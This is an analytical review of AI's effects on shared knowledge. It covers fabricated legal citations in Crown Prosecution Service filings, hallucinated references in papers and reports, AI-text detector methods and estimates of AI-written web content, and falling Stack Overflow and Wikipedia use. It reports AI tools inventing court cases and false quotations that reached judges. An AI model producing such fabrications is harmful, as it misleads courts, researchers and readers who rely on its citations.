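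Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes appeals in which the main issue was whether a 2008 House of Lords decision still applied. To show that it did, a Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) lawyer cited two later cases that did not exist. A junior barrister working for the same side then repeated them in a second document. The false citations were already before the court when a judge gave permission for the appeals to go ahead, but nobody noticed them at that point.

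The junior barrister later could not find the cases and told the CPS, shortly before the other side raised the same problem. The CPS then gave the court an inaccurate account of who had found the error and, according to the Law Gazette, had to apologise a second time. The CPS said the citations had probably come from AI, but blamed the lawyer's failure to check them. Senior managers reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer and found no similar problems.

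Lee warns that people who see a false citation in several documents may assume that somebody has already checked it. The same may happen in science. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that exist only as entries in other papers' reference lists. Someone who looks up an invented title may find such an entry and conclude that the work is real.

The second CPS case concerned a boy accused of committing a serious offence when he was 11. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution, and her written record referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*. A more senior prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers received the record in October and discovered that *R v J* did not exist. The prosecutor said she had meant a 2009 House of Lords case with a similar name, but the boy's lawyers argued that the principles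 she had relied on weren't in that case.

On 29 October two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error made no difference. Rose (2026) quotes their reasoning in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. Several of the principles the prosecutor had attributed to *R v J* were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others. A fabricated reference can therefore accompany a correct statement, but readers still cannot check the statement at its supposed source.

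The judgment doesn't mention AI. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) attributes the claim that AI was involved to the *Guardian*, which understands that *R v J* appeared in an AI summary above the results of an internet search. The CPS confirmed only that the error came from legal research on the internet. If the *Guardian* is right, the prosecutor may have thought she was just searching the web, not using AI.

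### Reports by consultancies and public bodies

Reports by large organisations have contained the same kind of error. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes many hallucinations in the firm's report. Retraction Watch reported that a World Bank paper on obesity contained at least 14 fake references.

These examples show that fabricated references can get past organisations with large staffs and reputations to protect. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody has audited consultancy or government reports on the scale of the scientific audits. Such reports have no standard index of references, and they often make factual claims without citing anything.

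### What a rising or falling count can't show

Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the 719 cases then listed in Charlotin's database were very few compared with all the cases that reach American courts each year. Charlotin himself told Robert that he doesn't think there are many, all things considered. But nobody knows how many filings used AI, so the database can't be used to calculate how often AI users let a false citation through.

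The database also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed. In Canada, National Magazine says the same of a count of 249 cases, which includes only those that judges catch and write about. The total could therefore rise because judges become more vigilant, even if lawyers and litigants behave as before. Suppose they file 1,000 documents with invented cases every year. If judges notice and write about 20 per cent of them one year and 60 per cent the next, the recorded number triples.

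Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the apparent fall to better models and tools, which is plausible, but the recent counts will probably grow as he finds more cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. The database listed only 712 at the end of December 2025, so he must have found more than 200 of them later.

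The definition also affects the count. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes one in which a police officer asked Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into a statement that would make a judge weep. A search for citations of invented cases would miss this serious misuse of AI. Lee's list, by contrast, includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

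Errors may also be getting harder to find. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) cites a US federal appeals court, which said in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. Confirming only that a cited case exists won't catch these. Better tools don't necessarily prevent them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which leading legal research systems that look up real sources still hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

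Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations are a bigger problem in science than invented ones. He may be right, but people also misdescribed sources before chatbots. Topaz and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found some kind of error in about a quarter of references in medical journals. To measure AI's contribution, auditors would have to sample citations made before and after 2022, read the cited works, and compare how often they support the claims made about them.

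### Do the responses work?

Courts have responded mainly with penalties. According to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*, a federal court in Oregon imposed more than $100,000 in sanctions on one lawyer in early 2026, compared with the $5,000 fine in *Mata*. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the penalty often depended on whether people admitted the error promptly or tried to hide it. This gives lawyers a reason to admit errors, although a fine for the original error may do more to make them check their filings.

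Some courts also expect the other side to look for fabricated citations. The ABA Journal describes a case in which a court fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing them but refused to award legal fees to the opposing lawyers, partly because they hadn't reported the fabrications. Opponents already have a reason to look up the cases cited against them, so this could be an effective check where both sides have lawyers.

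One US court system has changed its rules to require that filings include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Lawyers already had a duty not to cite invented cases, so the rule mostly serves as a reminder. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI, ethics opinions and training courses, though these measures may have prevented some cases.

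The CPS's experience gives some reason to doubt that an AI policy is enough. The CPS says it has a strict one that requires human checks for accuracy. Yet the second prosecutor cited *R v J* on 21 April 2026, after the CPS had written to the High Court about the invented extradition cases on 3 March. A rule about AI may do little for someone who thinks she is only searching the web. A rule that lawyers must open every case they cite would apply whether or not they knew they were using AI.

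Scientific publishers have been slower to act on papers already in print. By February 2026, they had not corrected or taken any other action on more than 98 per cent of the papers that Topaz and colleagues flagged, though some of the papers were only weeks old and their publishers may not have known about the problem. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts back to their authors if they contain suspicious references, and usually rejects them if more than a small proportion of the references are suspicious. PLOS was still exploring ways to screen references across all its journals.

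Editors also disagree about what to do when they find fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, would retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly to make authors check more carefully. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the fabricated references, and would correct the others. His approach seems fairer to readers who need the underlying results, since 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two fabrications. A correction has little consequence for a careless author, but journals could deal with that separately, for example by checking the author's next submissions more closely.

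Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review. Hicks's organisation, Free Law Project, offers free tools that compare legal citations with real court records. These checks are cheap, but a crude one would flag many real references. Zhao and colleagues' first search failed to match 4.9 per cent of references. At that rate, if 0.27 per cent of a journal's references were fabricated and the search flagged them all, only about one flagged reference in 18 would be fake. A journal should therefore ask authors to supply a link or a copy of each flagged work before it accuses anyone of fabrication.

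No one has yet shown how much any of these measures reduces fabricated references. The fall in court cases in 2026 could come from penalties, better chatbots, automatic checks or delays in recording cases. A publisher could get a clearer answer by introducing automatic checks at some of its journals a year before the others, then auditing both groups. It should also have people read a sample of the cited works, in case authors replace invented references with real ones that don't support their claims.

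## How much online text AI writes, and what it does to shared knowledge

People can rely on a chatbot's answer without knowing it, because someone else may have pasted the answer into a web page. An error that person missed can then reappear in search engines' summaries of the page and in the answers of new models trained on it. Researchers estimate how much AI-written text is online by running AI-text detectors over large samples of web pages.

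### How detectors work, and how to correct for their errors

An AI-text detector estimates from a text's wording whether a language model wrote or heavily edited it. The company Pangram trains its detectors on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Another detector, Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, because models tend to write more predictable prose than people do. Both analyze only the finished text, without any record of how it was written.

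A detector flags some human text by mistake (false positives) and misses some AI text. The share of pages it flags is therefore a mixture:

flagged share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate.

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

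Suppose a detector flags 10 per cent of pages and catches 90 per cent of those written by AI. If its false-positive rate is 1 per cent, the true share of AI-written pages is about 10 per cent. If the rate is 5 per cent, the true share is only about 6 per cent, and people wrote nearly half of the flagged pages. The false-positive rate matters less when AI text is common. If the detector flags half of all pages, the true share is about 55 per cent with a 1 per cent false-positive rate and 53 per cent with a 5 per cent rate.

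Researchers can measure a detector's false positives by running it on web pages published before ChatGPT. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this with pages from 2019 to 2021 in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They had set Pangram's free detector to flag 1 per cent of human text in a standard test collection, but it flagged 4.5 per cent of the English web pages and 28.5 per cent of the bilingual ones. The mistakes clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered them. A detector's error rate on a standard test is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on web pages.

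The true-positive rate is harder to measure because nobody knows which recent pages a model wrote. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applies the correction to scientific papers and assumes that the detector misses almost no AI text. If the detector misses more than that, the paper's estimates are too low.

"AI text" can also mean anything from a page that a model wrote alone to one whose grammar it corrected. In one test collection, Pangram's free detector flagged 94 per cent of the texts that people wrote with a model, while Binoculars flagged 34 per cent. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had models polish abstracts written by people, and a Pangram detector flagged 64 to 80 per cent of them, depending on the test. When the researchers rewrote AI text to make it look human, detectors missed more than 96 per cent of it. A student who uses AI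 within the rules may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who cheats and disguises the AI text.

For this reason, a detector is better at estimating the total amount of AI text than at judging one person, and no correction formula can settle an individual case. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The writer denies using AI, and according to Visokay and colleagues, the question was unresolved when they wrote.

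### Why the estimates run from 10 to 50 per cent

In the Pew Research Center report *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of the web about once a month. They found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10 per cent of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found such signs on about 35 per cent of new websites by mid-2025. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that AI writes about half of new online articles. These figures are not directly comparable because the first covers archived pages, the second new websites and the third new articles.

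| Source | What it counts | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles written mostly by AI | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |

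Pew's 10 per cent is low mainly because much of the web predates ChatGPT. Pew's detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before the release, so false positives can explain only a small part of the total. The 35 per cent comes only from pages with a publication date in their code, which according to Pew's methodology are 10 to 15 per cent of all pages and not a random selection. If AI text were as common on undated pages of the same age, about a quarter of all pages would have to be newer than ChatGPT for the overall figure to be 10 per cent. If more than a quarter are newer, AI text must be less common on new pages without a date than on new pages with one.

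Pew notes that its 35 per cent matches the figure from Dolezal and colleagues, but this is partly a coincidence. Pew's figure covers everything dated from December 2022 to July 2026, including the early months when little AI text existed, while Dolezal's covers new pages in mid-2025. Dolezal and colleagues also took one page per website, which gives a small business's site as much weight as a newspaper's, and judged each page by its longest paragraph.

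Graphite counts only articles and lists of at least 100 words that carry a date and are marked as articles in the page's code. Its definition of AI text is stricter, requiring that a model wrote most of the article, so its higher figure probably reflects the kind of page it counts. People who publish articles to attract search traffic have a strong reason to produce them cheaply. Graphite measured false positive and false negative rates below 2 per cent, so a flagged share of 50 per cent needs almost no correction for detector errors.

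Graphite also found that the share had stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025. Graphite suggests that publishers stopped increasing their use of AI because AI articles do badly in search results. It is a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors, so this explanation suits its business. Another possibility is that more publishers now edit AI drafts before posting them. Graphite tested its detectors only on unedited AI articles. If the detectors miss more of the edited ones, the measured share could stay level while the true share rises.

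### A newer and higher estimate

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages and corrected for the detector's false positives and false negatives. They estimate that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. For English-only pages, their estimate was 32.8 per cent, more than three times Pew's estimate, although both used the same free Pangram detector on the same archive.

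Several differences between the studies could account for much of this gap. Pew did not correct for AI text that its detector missed. If the detector caught 72.5 per cent, the rate Visokay and colleagues measured for fully AI-written English, Pew's estimate would rise from 10 per cent to about 13. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which left 58 per cent of the pages in the archive. Pew reports no such minimum. If Pew's sample also included bilingual pages, the comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues would be about 28 per cent, and if the excluded pages contained no AI text, it would fall to about 16. These adjustments narrow the gap to about 3 percentage points. The true gap is probably wider because every assumption favours agreement, but the choice of pages clearly matters as much as the detector.

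Visokay and colleagues also found that growth had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since then. The AI share of all pages can rise even if, as Graphite found, the share of new articles stays constant. If a web of 1,000 human-written pages gained 100 pages a year, half of them written by AI, the AI share would be 4.5 per cent after one year, 8.3 after two and 11.5 after three. The yearly increase shrinks in this example, but Visokay and colleagues found that it grew. This may be because people are publishing more pages each year, rewriting old ones, or increasingly using AI for pages that Graphite leaves out, such as shops and company websites.

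All four groups relied at least partly on Pangram's detectors, so they may share its mistakes. When Visokay and colleagues compared two Pangram detectors, the commercial version missed 36 per cent of the AI texts that the free version had missed, but only 4 per cent of those the free version had caught. Pangram also gave Dolezal's team a grant and Visokay's team free use of its software. Both teams say the company did not influence their research decisions. Graphite also used two detectors from other companies, which showed a similar trend, so the rise is unlikely to come from a quirk of Pangram's.

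### Pages published are not pages read

Most of the new AI text is on websites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by how many well-connected sites link to them. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 per cent in the least central. The two least central groups, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, accounted for 79 per cent of the increase in AI text since 2021.

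If someone spent 90 per cent of her reading time on sites in the most central group and the rest on sites in the least central, about 13 per cent of the pages she read would contain AI text, roughly half the share across the web. But links are only a rough guide to readership, and the sample leaves out most of social media. Graphite says that AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT, but it did not measure how many people read them.

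Government and university sites have little AI text by either estimate. Pew flagged about 1 per cent of their pages in 2026, not far above the rate before ChatGPT, though the government figure is based on about five flagged pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate about 6 per cent for each. A government page about vaccines matters much more to shared knowledge than a dog walker's website, so the low figures for these sites make the overall total less worrying.

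### More cheerful and more alike

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common fears about AI text. They asked 853 American adults whether they agreed with each one, then looked for each effect in 33 monthly samples of web pages. The last two columns show the correlation between each measure and the monthly share of AI text, and the probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance.

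| Fear | Adults who agreed | Correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less varied | 61% | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| False information increases | Majority | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | 72% | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Articles link to fewer sources | 70% | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Texts grow longer but have less content | 61% | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Writing styles become uniform | 83% | 0.24 | 0.17 |

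(The published percentages for false information add up to 110, so the table gives only the majority. For links, a negative correlation would support the fear.)

Only the fears about variety and cheerfulness had clear support. But the share of AI text rose over the whole period, so it would correlate with almost anything else that rose. A direct comparison of pages is more useful. AI pages averaged 0.70 for positive sentiment and other pages 0.34. Some of this difference may come from the subject, since people often use AI for marketing, which is cheerful whoever writes it.

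Two other sources support this result. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that petitions became modestly more positive after the platform added an AI writing tool. Petitions usually complain about something, so marketing can't explain that change. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that when the models Llama and DeepSeek imitated news articles written by people, their versions were more positive.

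The evidence on variety is weaker. Dolezal and colleagues converted each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar pairs of pages were. Pairs of AI pages scored 0.070 on average and pairs of other pages 0.053, on a scale where two pages with the same meaning score 1. AI pages were therefore about a third more similar to one another, but the typical pair still had very little in common. The news study found that AI imitation can even make news more varied, but the versions by Llama and DeepSeek contained fewer of the names and numbers that readers need to check a story.

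Dolezal and colleagues found no rise in false statements, but their test was too small to rule one out. A model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people each checked the claims from five pages. That is at most 250 pages over 33 months, or about eight pages and 38 claims a month. If 5 per cent of claims were false, the checkers would find about two a month, and a rise to three would be hard to distinguish from chance. Checkers could also answer that there was not enough evidence, which did not count as an error. This would hide made-up claims about obscure subjects, where models are especially likely to produce them.

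The public was most worried about style, and the two main sources seem to disagree about it. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant change, but they measured style by comparing sequences of three letters, which may miss the habits that readers notice. Pew counted those habits directly on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes roughly doubled, from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and Oxford commas rose by 63 per cent. Words typical of AI text, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled, but nearly all of that rise came by early 2024, even though AI text kept spreading. Newer models may have stopped using some of these words. The early 2023 figures also come from pages that were only weeks or months old, so that sample may be unusual.

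Fear of falsehoods can itself cause harm. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that people who expect online text to be unreliable may also discount accurate pages, which would be a form of under-reliance. In their survey, 88 per cent of people who seldom used AI believed in the harms, compared with 76 per cent of regular users, counting only those with an opinion.

### AI writing in science

Researchers can estimate AI use in scientific papers without classifying individual papers, so they don't have to accuse anyone. Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of abstracts that people write alone and 10 per cent of those that models edit. If it appears in 3 per cent of this year's abstracts, models edited about 22 per cent of them. The same arithmetic is used to correct for a detector's errors. Liang and others, whose work Visokay and colleagues describe, use shifts in many words at once. The method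 assumes that people's own vocabulary has stayed the same.

That assumption can fail. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) looked for AI-typical wording and formatting in answers on a network of question sites. Answers on sites with a lot of code seemed to grow longer after ChatGPT's release, but this continued a trend that began in 2019. AI-typical words also became more common among people who had posted both before and after the release. They may have started using chatbots or picked up the words from reading, and word counts can't show which.

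Detectors give another estimate. In the study of academic integrity, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Among those from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9 per cent and GPTZero 8.9 per cent. When the researchers polished abstracts with AI, Pangram caught 64 to 80 per cent of them and GPTZero 38 to 49 per cent. If authors mostly use AI for polishing, correcting for the missed text gives similar estimates of how many abstracts had AI help, at 19 to 23 per cent for Pangram and 18 to 23 per cent for GPTZero. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on authors using AI in much the same way as the researchers did. It also doesn't show that AI supplied the ideas or made the science worse.

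AI-written peer reviews are a more direct threat to quality, because journals and conferences rely on reviewers to find what authors missed. Russo and others, also cited by Visokay and colleagues, studied reviews at ICLR, a large AI conference. They found that AI-assisted reviews were widespread and raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. They estimated the share of AI-assisted reviews by subtracting the detector's false-positive rate from the share it flagged, which gives a minimum. If 10 per cent of reviews were flagged and the false-positive rate was 1 per cent, the estimate would be 9 per cent.

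A higher score may sometimes be fairer, since human reviewers can be harsh or careless. The greater danger is that several reviewers consult the same model and miss the same flaw, as with the voters in the theory section. An editor could then mistake their agreement for confirmation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a classifier to estimate how often two reviews of a paper from a Nature-family journal raise similar points. The classifier wrongly matches 3.2 per cent of points that differ, so a raw overlap of 5 per cent would mean a true overlap of about 2 per cent.

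AI can also make good prose less useful as a sign of careful work. Suppose half of all papers are careful, and 80 per cent of the careful ones but only 20 per cent of the careless ones are well written. A reader who sees good prose can be 80 per cent sure that the paper is careful. If AI raises those figures to 95 and 90 per cent, she can be only 51 per cent sure.

In the experiment with consultants, wrong recommendations written with AI were better argued than right ones written without it. On the petition platform, the AI tool changed the style of petitions but not how well they did. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) suggests that some readers at universities have begun to treat AI prose as a bad sign. That could be unfair to an applicant who used AI only to correct her English. Good prose was also never a fair test of scientists writing in a second language,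 so a journal that stops rewarding it may judge their work better if its reviewers look at the methods instead.

### Fewer questions in public

Stack Overflow, the question site for programmers, now gets less than 1% as many new questions a month as it did at its peak. PPC Land reports 1,442 in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014. The decline started around 2014, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*, so AI can't be responsible for all of it. Many users also blame hostile moderators, according to Briefly's *Stack Overflow in freefall*.

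However, moderation and the older decline do not explain why the fall has been so fast recently. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862 questions in December 2025, 78 per cent fewer than a year earlier. The theory section's comparison with similar platforms found a fall of about a quarter in ChatGPT's first six months. That comparison is still the better measure of AI's early effect because it allows for other causes.

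The questions people still ask on Stack Overflow are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) classified 54,600 of the site's questions by difficulty. Basic questions made up about 33 per cent before generative AI and 6.7 per cent three years after its release. Even if the total number of questions had only halved, the number of basic questions would have fallen by about 90 per cent. The code in the questions also became more complex.

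Losing basic questions may do little harm, since many probably repeated old ones and a chatbot can answer them at once. Neha Sharma and a colleague studied 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions up to 2023, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and found that questions combining topics in a new way rose by 3.9 per cent, or about 1,672 a month, after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that programmers were still contributing something new, but the total number of questions has fallen so far since 2023 that the number of these new combinations can't have stayed that high.

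Stack Overflow's decline may also do harm that takes years to appear. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites work showing that newer users account for most of the decline, while experienced users have stayed active. Someone who asks basic questions this year may answer difficult ones in five years. If beginners never join, the site will lose its experts as they retire or lose interest, and the harder questions may go unanswered.

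A fall in questions after 2022 isn't enough evidence to blame AI. On a site for developers using the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from about three hours to thirteen. But *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) notes that questions had already fallen by 64 per cent in an earlier cryptocurrency slump, and that a second slump coincided with ChatGPT's arrival. The number of experts answering questions had also begun to fall years earlier.

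On Reddit, a large discussion site, requests for information did not fall after ChatGPT's launch. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a drop of more than 3.4 per cent over its main comparison period. Redditors may want other people's experience as well as a fact, or may enjoy the conversation, whereas a programmer with an error message usually just wants to fix the error.

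### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia faces a different problem, because people can use its contents without visiting it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured what happened to its traffic after Google introduced AI summaries to all its American users in May 2024. They compared search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German, then repeated the comparison with French. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions live mostly in countries that did not yet have the summaries.

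Visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 per cent relative to the German ones and by 4.82 per cent relative to the French ones, a loss of about 100 million visits a month. If the whole effect came from American readers, their visits from search engines fell by roughly 12 to 14 per cent. Comparing languages gives stronger evidence than a decline in English visits alone, because any cause that affected all three languages equally would cancel out. Something else that affected only readers of the English articles in May 2024 could still have contributed.

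Wikipedia's total traffic figures are harder to interpret. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human visits over the preceding months were about 8 per cent lower than a year earlier, and blamed both AI and social media. Gizmodo reported that the Foundation had just changed how it separates people from bots, after an apparent surge of readers in Brazil turned out to be mostly automated. Bots produced more than 88 billion page views in 2025, according to Pew Research Center, so even a small change in how many are mistaken for human views can affect the human total.

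404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits may lead to fewer volunteers and donors. This is plausible, because editors often start as readers who notice a mistake. Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, gives longer trends in *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), a personal essay he wrote with Claude's help. He reports that since 2016 page views have fallen 9 per cent and new registrations 36 per cent, but edits have risen 37 per cent. He thinks the encyclopedia has never been better, though it depends on fewer people.

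Much of that change happened before ChatGPT existed. Henner blames a shift towards phones, social media and short fragments of information, and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Lyu and others that better isolates AI's effect. It found that after ChatGPT's release, popular recent articles whose content resembled ChatGPT's answers lost more readers than other articles. It found weaker evidence that people also edited those articles less.

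AI summaries can also send people to a site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite another study in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after Google introduced its summaries, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit. How a site fares may therefore depend partly on whether a summary gives people a reason to click. Someone who wants the date of a battle, for example, has no reason to open Wikipedia if the summary includes the date.

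### Which predicted harms have appeared?

The best-supported prediction is that people will share less of what they learn. The fall in Stack Overflow questions is too large and too recent for older causes alone to explain, and it is steepest for the questions a chatbot can answer most easily. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues also predicts that people will learn less, but a count of questions can't show whether they do. A programmer who solves a problem with a chatbot may learn as much as she would have from a stranger's answer, but nobody else can read the conversation.

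The loss would become serious if chatbots then got worse at answering new questions. Their developers can partly replace public answers with manuals, working code and their own users' conversations, though the knowledge in those conversations belongs to a few companies. Researchers could test for a decline by asking current chatbots about software tools released before and after 2023, matched for popularity and quality of manuals. If the chatbots did clearly worse on the newer tools, missing public discussion would be a likely cause.

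Peterson's prediction that rare knowledge will become rarer has only indirect support. AI-written pages resemble one another more than human-written pages do, but average similarity can rise even if rare subjects keep all their pages. To test the prediction directly, researchers would have to count the pages on each of a set of obscure subjects and check whether search engines and chatbots still lead people to those pages.

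Researchers have not established whether falsehoods have become more common overall. Dolezal's test could have missed a substantial increase, but the audits found a clear rise in fabricated references, which researchers can count across millions of papers. To answer the question for the web as a whole, researchers need a larger test that samples thousands of claims, separates human from AI pages on the same subjects, and gives more weight to pages that people read.

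Wikipedia has lost readers to AI, but there is little sign so far that its articles have become less reliable. A fall in editing would probably take years to show in the articles, as facts went out of date and nobody corrected them. A quarter of web pages may now contain AI text, but this does not show that model collapse is near, because developers choose what they train on and the share of AI text in their training data may be quite different.
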